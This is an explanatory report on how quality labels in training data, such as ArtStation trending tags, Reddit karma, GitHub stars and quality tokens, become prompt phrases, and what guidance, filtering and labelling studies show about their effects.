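# What quality phrases in prompts reveal about a generative model's notion of good output

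## How a label in the training data becomes a request in a prompt

Generative models produce pictures, text or computer code from a written request, called a prompt. Their users have learned that adding a few words to the prompt can improve the result even when those words describe nothing in particular. A quality phrase, or incantation, is a group of such words that users found by trial and that the model's makers did not deliberately build into the model. It works because the model learned from data in which marks of approval accompanied the examples that people liked. A quality label is any mark attached to a training example that indicates how good the example is, whether a crowd, a website or another program assigned it.

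*Writing good VQGAN+CLIP prompts part one*, Unlimited Dream Co.'s guide for people who make art with AI, compares two prompts. "A stone temple" produces a plain picture of a temple. Adding "Trending on Artstation" produces a painterly one with a lot of cyan, red and purple, and with some monks that the prompt didn't mention. Both runs used the same seed, the number that fixes the random starting point, so the added words account for the whole difference. ArtStation is a site where digital artists show their work, and it leans heavily towards science fiction and concept art. The example leaves open whether the phrase is a request for a better picture of a temple or for the sort of picture that does well on ArtStation.

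### What the model learns

An image generator learns from pictures paired with the words that accompanied them. From these pairs it learns a probability distribution, which is how likely different pictures are for any given words. Conditioning means generating output given a label or phrase, so that the output tends to resemble the training examples that carried it. If a phrase often accompanied admired pictures, using it in a prompt makes the output more like those pictures in everything they had in common, including features that had nothing to do with why people admired them.

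Bayes' rule puts this in one line. Write x for an output, y for the words or label, and ∝ for "is proportional to":

p(x|y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x)

The left side is the chance of an output given the words. On the right, p(x) is how common that kind of output is in the training data, and p(y|x) is how often that kind of output carried those words. The system behind the temple pictures keeps these two factors in separate networks. VQGAN makes images that look like the ones it learned from, which roughly corresponds to p(x), and CLIP scores how well an image fits the words, which roughly corresponds to p(y|x). The system alternates between the two for hundreds of iterations. Later generators use a single network for both.

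A training set might contain 1,000 images, of which 100 are fantasy paintings. The tag "trending" appears on 60 of the fantasy paintings and 90 of the other 900 images. A user who asks for nothing in particular gets a fantasy painting 10% of the time. A user who asks for "trending" draws from the 150 tagged images, of which 60, or 40%, are fantasy paintings. The formula gives the same answer: (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4.

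This calculation doesn't take the quality of the pictures into account. The share of fantasy rises to 40% whether the fantasy painters were better artists or people who like fantasy click more. The tag may also pick out the better landscapes. The user then gets both some improvement and some drift towards fantasy, and can't tell from the output which is which. Naming the subject in the prompt limits the drift, although the monks still appeared.

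The tag's effect depends on the ratio between 0.6 and 0.1. If 60% of the other images had also carried the tag, asking for it would have left the share of fantasy at 10%. This may be why many words of praise do so little. In *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models*, Witteveen and Andrews (2022) made over 15,000 images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released that year, changing the prompt while holding the seed and the base prompt constant. Simple descriptive words changed the picture relatively little, nouns changed it a good deal, and artists' names changed it most, with average scores of 0.66, 0.51 and 0.47 on one measure of similarity to the original picture. "Beautiful volumetric lighting" had little impact, while "ambient lighting" could alter what was in the scene. The pattern would be explained by the fact that an artist's name applies to a narrow group of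 training pictures and a vague adjective to almost any, though Witteveen and Andrews did not test that explanation. They also measured only how much a picture changed, not whether it improved.

### Turning up the pull of the prompt

Image generators rarely leave the formula as it stands. They add guidance, a setting that strengthens the pull of the prompt on the output. In the ideal version, guidance raises the second factor to a power w:

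p(x) p(y|x)ʷ

At w = 1 this is ordinary conditioning. In the example, each further increase of 1 in w multiplies the odds of a fantasy painting by six, the ratio of 0.6 to 0.1.

| Kind of image | Chance of carrying the tag | No request (w = 0) | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy painting | 0.6 | 10% | 40% | 80% | 96% |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 90% | 60% | 20% | 4% |

A tag that 40% of fantasy paintings never had now yields almost nothing but fantasy paintings.

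The method in general use comes from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). It applies to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, following a network's estimate of the direction toward more likely pictures. Ho and Salimans trained a single network to make this estimate both with and without a label by dropping the label from a random share of the training examples. During generation, the network makes both estimates at every step. By Bayes' rule, the difference between them is the direction in which p(y|x) grows. The model starts from the estimate without the label and adds w times the difference, so a w above 1 takes it past the ordinary labelled estimate. (Ho and Salimans count only the excess over ordinary conditioning, so a power of 3 is a w of 2 in their notation.) The resulting pictures are sharper and more typical,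 but less varied. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method.

Real samplers only approximate the formula. They work through a series of noisy versions of the picture, and raising a distribution to a power before adding noise gives a different result from raising it afterwards. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) found the exact solution for a case in which the "picture" is a single number. Ordinary conditioning gives that number a variance of 1. At a power of 3, the formula gives a variance of 0.5, while one standard sampler, which adds fresh noise as it goes, gives about 0.39, and another, which does not, gives 0.25. Both samplers therefore produce less variety than the formula prescribes.

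The samplers' output also differs from what the formula predicts. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) considers two classes of data that do not overlap. Every point in the wanted class then has p(y|x) = 1, so raising p(y|x) to a power should change nothing. Yet the guided sampler concentrates its output towards the edge of the class farthest from the other class, which Chidambaram and colleagues describe as a drift towards "archetypes". If quality tags behave like these classes, strong guidance on a tag produces the pictures least like untagged ones, and those need not be the pictures that the raters liked best.

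Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues wrote in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (November 2026) that guidance is widely used but still poorly understood. In their mathematical model, guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each kind of output. It also clusters outputs around a single picture, the one the sampler would produce if it started with no noise. They found both effects in large image models, though the clustering was limited. The 96% in the table therefore applies to the ideal formula, and a real generator at the same setting may produce a different figure.

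### Four ways in for a label

Labels reach the training data in different ways. Some were already in the captions. People who collect pictures from the web also collect the surrounding text, and if that text names the site or mentions a prize, the model learns to associate those words with the pictures, even though nobody planned it. "Trending on ArtStation" is one such label, and users had to discover it.

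Metadata is information about a document that is not part of its content, such as its web address, date or star count. Bare training text doesn't include metadata, so a developer has to add it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) did this by putting each document's web address before its text.

Developers can also create the labels themselves by scoring the examples and writing the results into the data as ordinary words. In image captions, these words are called quality tags, such as "masterpiece" or "score_9". Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) did the same for text and code in *Introspective X Training*, using five labels from "[low]" to "[high]".

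Finally, control tokens are special symbols placed before text in training so that a user can later ask for text of that kind. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used one symbol for good passages and another for bad. A control token gets its meaning only from the examples it was attached to. "Masterpiece", by contrast, has long been used in museum catalogues and advertising, and a model trained on such text may retain some of the word's associations from there.

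The first large language model built around codes of this sort was CTRL, which Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained at the software company Salesforce. It had 1.63 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and was then the largest publicly released language model. An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text, while CTRL learned p(x|c), the probability of a text given a code c. Keskar and colleagues took most of the codes from existing structure in the data. Wikipedia, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit forums each supplied codes, and many web documents came with their addresses. Given the opening "A knife", CTRL continues with a scream under the code for horror and with a satisfied customer's comments on kitchenware under the code for reviews.

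The web addresses show how much a model can take from a label. Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. For 2018 the model wrote about Trump and May, for 2014 about Obama and Cameron, and for September 2007 about Bush and Blair, although Blair had left office that June. The model used names that often appeared together in the training data, regardless of whether the meeting could have taken place.

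CTRL also accepted a kind of quality label, the star rating of a product review. Under "Rating: 5.0" it generated text saying that a hair product was "the best thing on my hair", and under "Rating: 1.0" that a purchase was "a complete waste of money". The five-star text is no better written than the one-star text. Customers had rated the products, not the writing, so the five-star label produced praise. Keskar and colleagues noted that such a model learns only which associations go with which sources, not whether an association is good or bad, true or false.

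### Labelling the data or filtering it

Developers can also use a quality score to filter data, discarding whatever scores badly. This is the usual practice for the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the common form. A developer trains a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from general web text, ranks all the web documents by the classifier's score, and keeps the top fraction.

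In the example of the 1,000 images, filtering by "trending" would leave 150. A model trained on only those would produce 40% fantasy paintings by default, the same share that users of a model trained on the full labelled set get by adding "trending" to the prompt. But users of the filtered model could not recover the original mixture, and the model would not have been trained on the other 850 images, which include 40 fantasy paintings. Labelling leaves p(x) unchanged and lets users choose when they write a prompt.

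The value of the discarded material depends on the task and the computing power available. Korbak and colleagues compared filtering with control tokens in small language models on three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and following a style guide for the programming language Python. Filtering suppressed unwanted output well, and it did better than the tokens on Python style. However, on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. The tokens mostly kept general ability at the level of ordinary training, except in writing working code, where filtering did better.

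Cui and colleagues tested the value of weaker examples more directly. They trained models on labeled mathematical text from the top quality tier alone, the top two tiers, and the top three. The wider sets gave better results throughout, and the model trained only on the top tier began to get worse with long training, probably because it had repeated the same few documents too often. Even the widest set left out the two lowest tiers, so the comparison is better evidence for keeping middling text than for keeping the worst.

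Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, went further and kept everything. Raw web text was the worst of the training sets they compared when computing power was limited, but with larger models and enough passes over the data it beat all five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept about 2% of the text. They attached no labels, so their result concerns only the harm done by discarding text. That harm grows as training runs grow, which makes labelling more attractive for developers who still want to tell good text from bad.

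### Three questions for any quality label

A quality label can fail in a prompt for any one of three reasons. The labeller may have measured something other than quality, the model may have learned to associate the label with something other than what the labeller measured, or the training examples may not contain what the user now asks for.

Quality labels in training data are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of quality itself. A star rating records whether a customer liked a product, a "trending" list records attention from one site's visitors, and a text filter's score records how closely a document resembles a set that somebody chose as good. Each can measure these things accurately and still be a poor guide to quality. CTRL's star ratings, for example, presumably reflected what reviewers thought of the products, but they didn't measure how well the reviews were written.

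A model learns from a label only what the labeled examples have in common, even when the label is accurate. Those examples share many features, and the raters may have cared about only one of them. Gao and colleagues replaced the web addresses they used as labels with scrambled strings that no longer looked like addresses, and concluded from this and related tests that a label's main role is to group documents by source. The wording can still matter when it is readable. Adding factquizmaster.com, a site that does not exist, to the prompt improved their model's answers to common-knowledge questions. So a model may respond to a label because of the examples that carried it, because of what its words mean elsewhere, or both, and the output alone is not enough to tell which.

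A quality label's usefulness also depends on the supply of examples that carry it. In one collection of computer code that Cui and colleagues used, only about 3.5% of the documents had the top label, and these tended to be formulaic and narrow in style. On a standard set of programming problems, the model solved 36% when the prompt asked for "[high]" and 45% when it asked for "[medium-low]", which had far more varied examples. Models can sometimes work around a lack of examples by combining things they learned separately. CTRL continued in French under the code for a politics forum, although Keskar and colleagues had found no French examples of that kind in its training data, which did contain plenty of French and plenty of politics. Users cannot make up for missing examples by increasing the guidance. Chidambaram and colleagues proved for their simple setting that if the model's estimates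 contain any error, strong enough guidance can push the output outside the range of the training data and distort it.

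## Karma and GitHub stars as measures of good text and code, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had voted for. Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web text, contained many pages that were mostly unintelligible, and sorting them by hand would have cost too much. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, instead used pages linked from Reddit, keeping only links that had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's running total of votes from other users. This left 45 million links. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they called WebText.

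Karma measures how popular a post is with Reddit users. Radford and colleagues took 3 karma as a rough sign that readers had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Karma doesn't distinguish useful explanations from jokes, so either could pass. Users voted on the Reddit post, including its headline, but the model learned from the linked page, which some voters presumably never opened. Relying on votes meant that nobody at OpenAI had to decide which pages were good. *WebText Background*, in the documentation for OpenWebText2, a later open version of the collection, describes what Reddit provides as "decentralized curation by design".

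WebText used karma only to filter pages, so the votes affected only what GPT-2 wrote by default. Because the training text didn't include karma counts, GPT-2 couldn't learn how a page with 3 karma differs from a page with 3,000, and its users couldn't ask for either.

The original WebText isn't public, so *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined an open replica called OpenWebText. It drew on about 311,000 web domains, but 1% of them supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, about 1.5% each, and British and American news outlets took most of the other top places. The text that passed the three-vote threshold therefore came largely from professional newsrooms. The voters were a narrow group too. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29.

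### Extending the votes to pages nobody voted on

Votes exist only for pages that somebody posted, and OpenAI needed more text than those pages provided for GPT-3, its much larger model of 2020. It went back to Common Crawl with a classifier of the kind described in the previous section, in this case a simple statistical model that weighs the words on a page. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers used WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as the reference text, the examples of good writing. The classifier gave every page in Common Crawl a score s between 0 and 1 for how much it looked like that text.

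The researchers didn't simply cut off the pages below some score. For each page they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small numbers and now and then a large one, and they kept the page if that number exceeded 1 − s. With the version of the distribution they used, the chance of keeping a page works out as

1 / (2 − s)^α

where α sets how strict the filter is. A page with a score of 1 always stays. At α = 3, a page with a score of 0.5 stays 30% of the time and a page with a score of 0 stays 12.5% of the time. At α = 9 those chances fall to 2.6% and 0.2%. OpenAI's researchers chose α so that the scores of the surviving pages would be spread in the same way as the scores of pages in WebText. Reddit's votes thus shaped the selection twice, once through the examples of good text and once through the strictness of the filter.

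*The Pile* (2021), a public training set of 800 gigabytes, copied this method with α = 3 and kept 24% of its Common Crawl pages. The filter's only examples of good text came from OpenWebText2, so a page that no Reddit user had seen could enter the training set because it used words like those on pages that Reddit users had liked.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the reweighting helped the model predict a range of text from outside its training data. But according to Gururangan and colleagues' summary of *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), aggressive filtering made models worse at the tasks used to test them. That paper describes a series of models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 40 gigabytes of text that had passed a filter of a different strength, so a stricter filter didn't leave its model with less text to train on.

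### Whose writing the classifier prefers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description to find out which text it scored highly. Their version distinguished reference text from ordinary web pages with 91.7% accuracy. They then applied it to 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit the purpose because they are all the same kind of publication, and each has a known location that researchers can match with census data.

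In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling its length raised the score by 9. These differences are consistent with a reference collection full of political news and long, impersonal articles.

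The researchers next compared the average scores of 968 schools. Schools in richer, better educated and more urban places scored higher, and each factor still had some effect with the others held constant. Any one of these differences went with a score one percentage point higher: a county population 14 percentage points more urban, a share of local adults with degrees 17 percentage points higher, home values twice as high, or a school four times as large. The individual effects are small, but they add up for a small school in a poor rural district. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

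One might answer that schools with more money produce better newspapers, in which case the classifier would be doing its job. Gururangan and colleagues had expected richer schools to publish more polished writing, and the school data can't separate polish from merit. They therefore compared the scores with three human judgements of quality:

| Human judgement | Material | Agreement with the classifier |
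|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' ratings of news outlets | 9,900 articles from reliable outlets, 7,700 from unreliable ones | No significant difference in scores |
| Examiners' marks for English essays | 12,100 essays from the TOEFL language exam | Weak (correlation of 0.12, where 1 is perfect) |
| Pulitzer Prizes | Winning books in several categories | Depended on genre: poetry and drama scored below fan fiction |

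The essays are the most informative of these, because many people answered the same question and trained examiners marked the answers. The classifier scored essays about whether advertisements exaggerate how good products are about 70 percentage points higher than essays about whether it is best to travel in a group. After controlling for the question, the examiner's mark made no significant difference to the classifier's score. Many of the travel essays drew on personal experience, and the classifier had already given lower scores to first-person writing in school newspapers.

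The study shows that the score tracked subject and register far more closely than accuracy or skill. These findings don't cover what GPT-3 itself wrote. A low score also didn't always exclude a page, since the random draw kept some low-scoring pages.

### What a quality classifier really selects

Developers disagreed about whether to filter with rules or classifiers. *Dolma* (2024), an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), uses simple rules instead of a classifier, such as removing lines that don't end in punctuation. These rules left the proportions of more and less Wikipedia-like pages unchanged, which suggests that rules and classifiers pick up different things. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several ways of filtering with a model and found that a simple word-based classifier worked best. It also tried different reference sets, including a mixture like GPT-3's.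 Its final filter took its good examples from instruction data and a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

Classifiers of this kind clearly improve test results. The usual explanation was that they find web pages resembling the good examples, and that a developer with enough good examples would train on those instead. Researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford tested this explanation in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* and found that it did not hold.

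They trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top fractions of a web collection, using several reference sets. As the filter became stricter, the models generally answered more questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. For most reference sets, the models got better at predicting the reference set at first and then got worse, though they should have improved steadily if the filter had been finding text like it. For two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference set less well than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

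The reason lies in what the score compares. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of reference and web documents, the score of a document x is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are how common that kind of document is in the reference set and on the web. Suppose that general tutorials make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, and that worked physics problems make up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web. Tutorials are ten times as common in the reference set, but they score only 0.67, while the physics problems score 0.99. The classifier ranks documents by the ratio of the two frequencies, just as the effect of a tag in the fantasy-painting example depended on a ratio. A high score therefore means that a document is unlike the ordinary web at least as much as it means that the document is like the reference set.

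The researchers split one reference set into ten parts by score. Stricter filtering made their models better at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest. As a side effect, the filter had effectively discarded the part of the reference set that looked most like ordinary web text, and this improved results on the tests they used.

A further experiment compared training on a classifier's selection with training on the reference text itself. Real reference sets are usually too small to train on, so the researchers built a large one from the top 20% of the web collection, as ranked by a first classifier. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. A second classifier used the same set as its reference to rank the web, and a model trained on the top 1% of that ranking reached 53.8%. The result is less surprising given that the top fifth of a web crawl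 still contains plenty of text to remove, but it contradicts the view that filtering is only a substitute for more reference text.

The researchers also tested whether the score measures quality. They reasoned that if one set of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner set should do better even on the dirtier text, because clean text is easier to learn from. The test mostly gave the expected order when they made text dirty on purpose by scrambling the words in some documents, but not when they ranked documents by a classifier's score. Models trained on some groups with average scores did better than the model trained on the top group, possibly because those groups were more varied.

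The classifiers' preferences for document length were accidents of which documents they were trained on. With a reference set of short question-and-answer texts, the classifier learned to favour short documents. Removing the shorter texts from the reference set didn't remove this preference, which disappeared only when the researchers also shortened the web documents used for comparison. The rebuilt GPT-3 classifier, whose reference set included books and encyclopedia articles, favoured long documents. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* concludes that such filters are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and that no reference set is best for every task.

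### Stars as a filter for code

Stars are the popularity signal on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Users give them to a repository, the folder that holds a project's files. Hudson Borges and Marco Tulio Valente surveyed 791 developers for *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) and found that three out of four considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Developers mostly gave stars to show appreciation or to bookmark a project. Few people who give a star have reviewed the code line by line. A star also applies to the whole repository, so a careless test script in a famous project has the same star count as the project's best file.

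Several early collections of training code used stars to decide what to keep. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, tested whether that helps. They belonged to BigCode, an open collaboration that builds language models for code, and they started with 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript from The Stack, BigCode's public collection of openly licensed code. They trained one model of 1.1 billion parameters on all of it, and then one model for each of four additional filters:

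- **Stars.** Keep only files from repositories with at least five stars. This removed about 69% of the data.
- **Comments.** Remove files in which comments make up less than 1% or more than 80% of the text. This removed about 20%.
- **Near-duplicates.** Remove more of the files that are almost copies of others, another 16% to 20% of files.
- **Characters per token.** Remove files that the model's vocabulary breaks into unusually small pieces, often a sign of junk. This removed about 4% to 5%.

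Two of the tests, HumanEval and MBPP, consist of short programming problems with hidden checks. A model gets credit for a problem if at least one of 100 attempts passes every check. In the third test, the model must reproduce a missing line exactly. The table gives the percentage of successes. These are old results from small models, and only the differences between columns matter now.

| Test | Language | No extra filter | Stars | Comments | Near-duplicates | Characters per token |
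|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Java | 35 | 30 | 35 | 38 | 35 |
| HumanEval | JavaScript | 33 | 30 | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| HumanEval | Python | 36 | 31 | 38 | 37 | 36 |
| MBPP | Java | 54 | 49 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| MBPP | JavaScript | 64 | 59 | 65 | 66 | 65 |
| MBPP | Python | 67 | 63 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Missing line | Java | 64 | 54 | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Missing line | JavaScript | 61 | 57 | 59 | 57 | 65 |
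| Missing line | Python | 42 | 37 | 44 | 45 | 45 |

The stars filter lowered the score in all nine rows, by 3 to 5 points on the programming problems and by 4 to 10 on filling in missing lines. No other filter consistently lowered scores. With a single attempt, the success rate on the JavaScript version of HumanEval also fell, from 12% to 8%.

The smaller amount of data may partly explain the result. The model trained on starred code had less than a third of the code and the same length of training, so it was trained on each file about three times as often. But it fell behind early in training, when repetition should have mattered least, and Ben Allal and colleagues concluded that the starred files were also worse training material. They didn't report a comparison with a random sample of the same size, which would have settled the question.

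The stars filter also raised Python's share of the training data from 28% to 32%. Python scores still fell, so the change in language mix doesn't explain the drop. It may explain why the filter helped slightly on just one test, writing short descriptions of Python functions, since models trained on a larger share of Python generally did better on that test.

Ben Allal and colleagues did not explain why a model should learn less from popular code. The tests may have been a poor match for it. HumanEval and MBPP test short, self-contained functions, which look more like exercises and small personal scripts than like parts of a large framework. More than 40% of the files in the collection had no stars. If so, stars may have measured something real about a project that had little to do with the task. For the final SantaCoder model, BigCode kept the comment and near-duplicate filters and dropped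 the stars filter.

### Stars as a label

For its next model, StarCoder, BigCode kept the unpopular code and labelled files by popularity. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) placed the repository name, file name and number of stars before the code in a training file. A special symbol introduced each item, which makes these control tokens in the sense of the previous section. They sorted the star counts into five buckets: 0, 1–10, 10–100, 100–1000 and more than 1000. This was meant to keep the model from learning associations with exact counts.

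They also left out most of the labels. Each of the three pieces of metadata, including the star count, appeared with a probability of 0.2, independently of the other two. A file therefore had all three less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) and none about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). They did this so that the model would work normally when a user supplied no metadata. Ho and Salimans had dropped labels at random for a related reason.

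This design avoids the main drawback of the SantaCoder filter because the model still learns from code with no stars. A user who wants code like that of popular projects can in principle ask for it by starting the prompt with the top star bucket. The programming tests that Li and colleagues reported for StarCoder don't compare prompts with different star counts, so they don't show whether asking for many stars improves the code. The SantaCoder results give some reason for doubt. If files from starred repositories were poorer preparation for short programming problems, asking for more code like them could make the answers worse. But asking could also help, since the model would now have learned from everything else too.

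Besides star counts, StarCoder's training data included GitHub discussions of bugs and proposed changes. Li and colleagues used the number of participants in a discussion as an indicator of its quality. They kept discussions between two or more people, and kept those with a single participant only if they were fairly short. They again used the count only as a filter and did not include it in the model's training text.

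### A comment that promises a correct solution

The BigCode team did test another kind of request. Its StarCoderBase model has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on more than 80 programming languages, and StarCoder is the same model after further training on Python. StarCoder sometimes gave effectively empty answers to programming problems, such as a comment reading "solution here" with no code after it. This was a plausible continuation because people who publish exercises leave such gaps for students to fill.

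Li (2023) presented a fix in the talk *Open and responsible development of Large Language Models for code*. The prompt began with a file name in a folder called "solutions", followed by the comment "Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise". The team found this wording by trying a few alternatives, so it is a quality phrase, although the symbol that introduces the file name was a control token they had added themselves.

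With this opening, StarCoder's single-attempt success rate on HumanEval rose from 33.6% to 40.8%, which in 2023 was a record for an openly available model. Its rate on MBPP fell from 52.7% to 49.5%. The same opening made almost no difference to StarCoderBase. CodeGen-16B-Mono, a Python model from Salesforce, had no symbol for file names, so it was given only the comment, and its rate fell from 29.3% to 28.1%.

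The opening probably steered StarCoder away from blank exercises, which are unlikely to appear in a "solutions" folder. The gain on HumanEval therefore doesn't prove that the model could write better code simply because it was asked to. The team changed the file name and the comment together and also lowered the temperature, which controls how random the output is, so the scores can't show how much the word "correct" contributed. OpenAI's code model Codex had already shown an effect in the opposite direction, giving buggier answers when the prompt contained buggy code. Li and colleagues left the prompt test out of the later version of *StarCoder*.

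### Bought stars

Karma and stars can indicate quality only if the approval is genuine, and GitHub stars are for sale. In late 2024, Hao He, Haoqin Yang and colleagues searched GitHub's records for accounts that did almost nothing except give stars and for groups of accounts that starred the same repositories at nearly the same time. They identified about 4.5 million suspected fake stars and found that the activity surged that year. Most of the repositories that received them were short-lived and spread malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Some ordinary projects also seemed to have bought stars, but the boost in attention lasted less than two months.

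BigCode had collected the code for SantaCoder by the end of 2022, before the surge in fake stars, so fake stars are an unlikely explanation for its result. They matter more for anyone who builds a star label today. A malware seller could buy the five stars needed to meet SantaCoder's threshold for very little money. StarCoder's top bucket is harder to reach, but a model can't distinguish bought stars from earned ones, and it would learn to associate the label with whatever files carried it. Quality tags for image generators, which were later based on votes on illustration sites, also depend on the votes being genuine.

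## Phrases that image makers found by trial, 2021 to 2023

The phrases that image makers began adding to prompts in 2021 had entered the training data by accident, through web captions, whereas developers had chosen to use karma and stars. On 5 January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, the scoring network behind the temple pictures, which it had trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. Within a day, hobbyists had worked out how to use CLIP to steer image generators that couldn't accept text prompts on their own.

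The first images were strange and abstract, and several months passed before anyone noticed how much a few extra words could change them. According to mlberkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a blog history written in mid-2021, a user called jbustter discovered on the chat server of the research group EleutherAI that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a prompt made the pictures look much more realistic. The programmer Aran Komatsuzaki, posting as arankomatsuzaki (2021), spread the news on Twitter on 31 May with the example "the angel of air. unreal engine", and reported that people were already calling it the "unreal engine trick". Soon people were combining phrases, as in a prompt for a hut in a blizzard that ended with "trending on artstation | unreal engine".

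### What the phrases name

Unreal Engine is software from Epic Games that draws the 3D scenes in video games. Pictures with its name in the caption tend to be game scenes, and in Unlimited Dream Co.'s test the phrase turned the plain stone temple into a realistic, wide-angled 3D view. Octane Render is a program that turns 3D models into finished pictures by calculating how light falls on them, and adding its name to a prompt gives the picture a similar computer-rendered finish. Neither name expresses approval, but both probably work as quality phrases because people who name their software in a caption are often showing polished work.

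"Trending on ArtStation" expresses approval, since it refers to the site's list of popular work. Unlimited Dream Co. wrote in its guide that the phrase had "almost become a cliché", but still recommended adding it to prompts for the vivid colours it produced.

The phrase "by Greg Rutkowski" refers to a living Polish artist who paints fantasy landscapes in a classical style and has illustrated games such as Magic: The Gathering, as MIT Technology Review reported in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022). Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* cites figures from the prompt search engine Lexica showing that users had put his name in prompts about 93,000 times, roughly ten times the count for Picasso, van Gogh or Leonardo. Imitations that carried his name were crowding his real paintings out of web search results.

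The image service NightCafe tested 126 phrases in its *VQGAN+CLIP Keyword Modifier Comparison*. Its testers made one picture from the prompt "Scary skeleton astronaut in space", then developed separate versions of it, each with a different phrase added. The names of 3D programs impressed them most. Adding "Unreal Engine" or "CryEngine", the names of two game engines, put the interior of a spaceship behind the skeleton. "Futuristic", "mystical" and "dream" hardly changed the picture. The testers suspected that these words were too broad to suggest any particular look.

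### How users learned the phrases

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2022) was the first systematic description of the practice. From October to December 2021, Oppenlaender observed and took part in the community of AI artists on Twitter, read their guides, and made 885 pictures with VQGAN+CLIP to learn the craft. The study sorted what people put in prompts into six types. Subject terms name what the picture shows. Style modifiers name a medium, a period or an artist. Image prompts are pictures that supply a subject or style. Quality boosters, such as "trending on artstation", "award-winning" and "masterpiece", are what this report calls quality phrases. Repeating terms restate part of the prompt for emphasis. Magic terms, such as "feed the soul", have little to do with the subject, and people add them in the hope of a surprise.

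Rutkowski's name worked as both a style modifier and a quality booster. Oppenlaender found that people often used it to boost quality because it added rich texture and a lot of detail, but it also added his style, which a trained eye could spot.

The taxonomy records what practitioners believed, and some of those beliefs did not hold up well when tested. Oppenlaender reported that "a very very very very very beautiful landscape" would probably give a better picture than the same prompt without repetition. Witteveen and Andrews repeated descriptive words up to five times in prompts for Stable Diffusion, a later generator, and found that this often had no effect or an unwanted one.

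Many people also copied the phrases without testing them. Disco Diffusion, a popular free generator, came with a sample prompt for a painting of a lighthouse that included "by greg rutkowski and thomas kinkade, Trending on artstation", so anyone who ran the program without changing its settings used two quality phrases. A phrase could therefore become common because people had seen it work or because it was in the example.

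People who hadn't seen such examples rarely came up with the phrases. *Prompting AI Art* (Oppenlaender, Linder and Silvennoinen, 2023) reports three studies run in May and June 2022, when few people had used an image generator, with 227 participants from a crowdsourcing site. The participants could tell which prompts would give good pictures, and they described the artworks they wanted in rich language. But almost none added keywords for style, and when 50 of them returned to improve their prompts, the pictures didn't get significantly better. Knowing English and having some taste wasn't enough, because the useful words depended on how strangers had captioned pictures on the web, and users had to learn those words from other users.

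### Testing the wording

Liu and Chilton (2022), in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, replaced this trial and error with five experiments. They used VQGAN+CLIP and prompts of the form "SUBJECT in the style of STYLE" to make 5,493 pictures, covering 51 subjects and 51 styles, and paid annotators to judge them.

Liu and Chilton first combined 12 subjects with 12 styles and phrased each combination in nine ways, such as "love in the style of abstract art" and "an abstract painting of love". The phrasing made no significant difference, so they advised users to think about the subject and style words and ignore the words that connect them. This evidence is weak because the two annotators agreed on which pictures stood out hardly more often than by chance, so the test could have missed a real effect.

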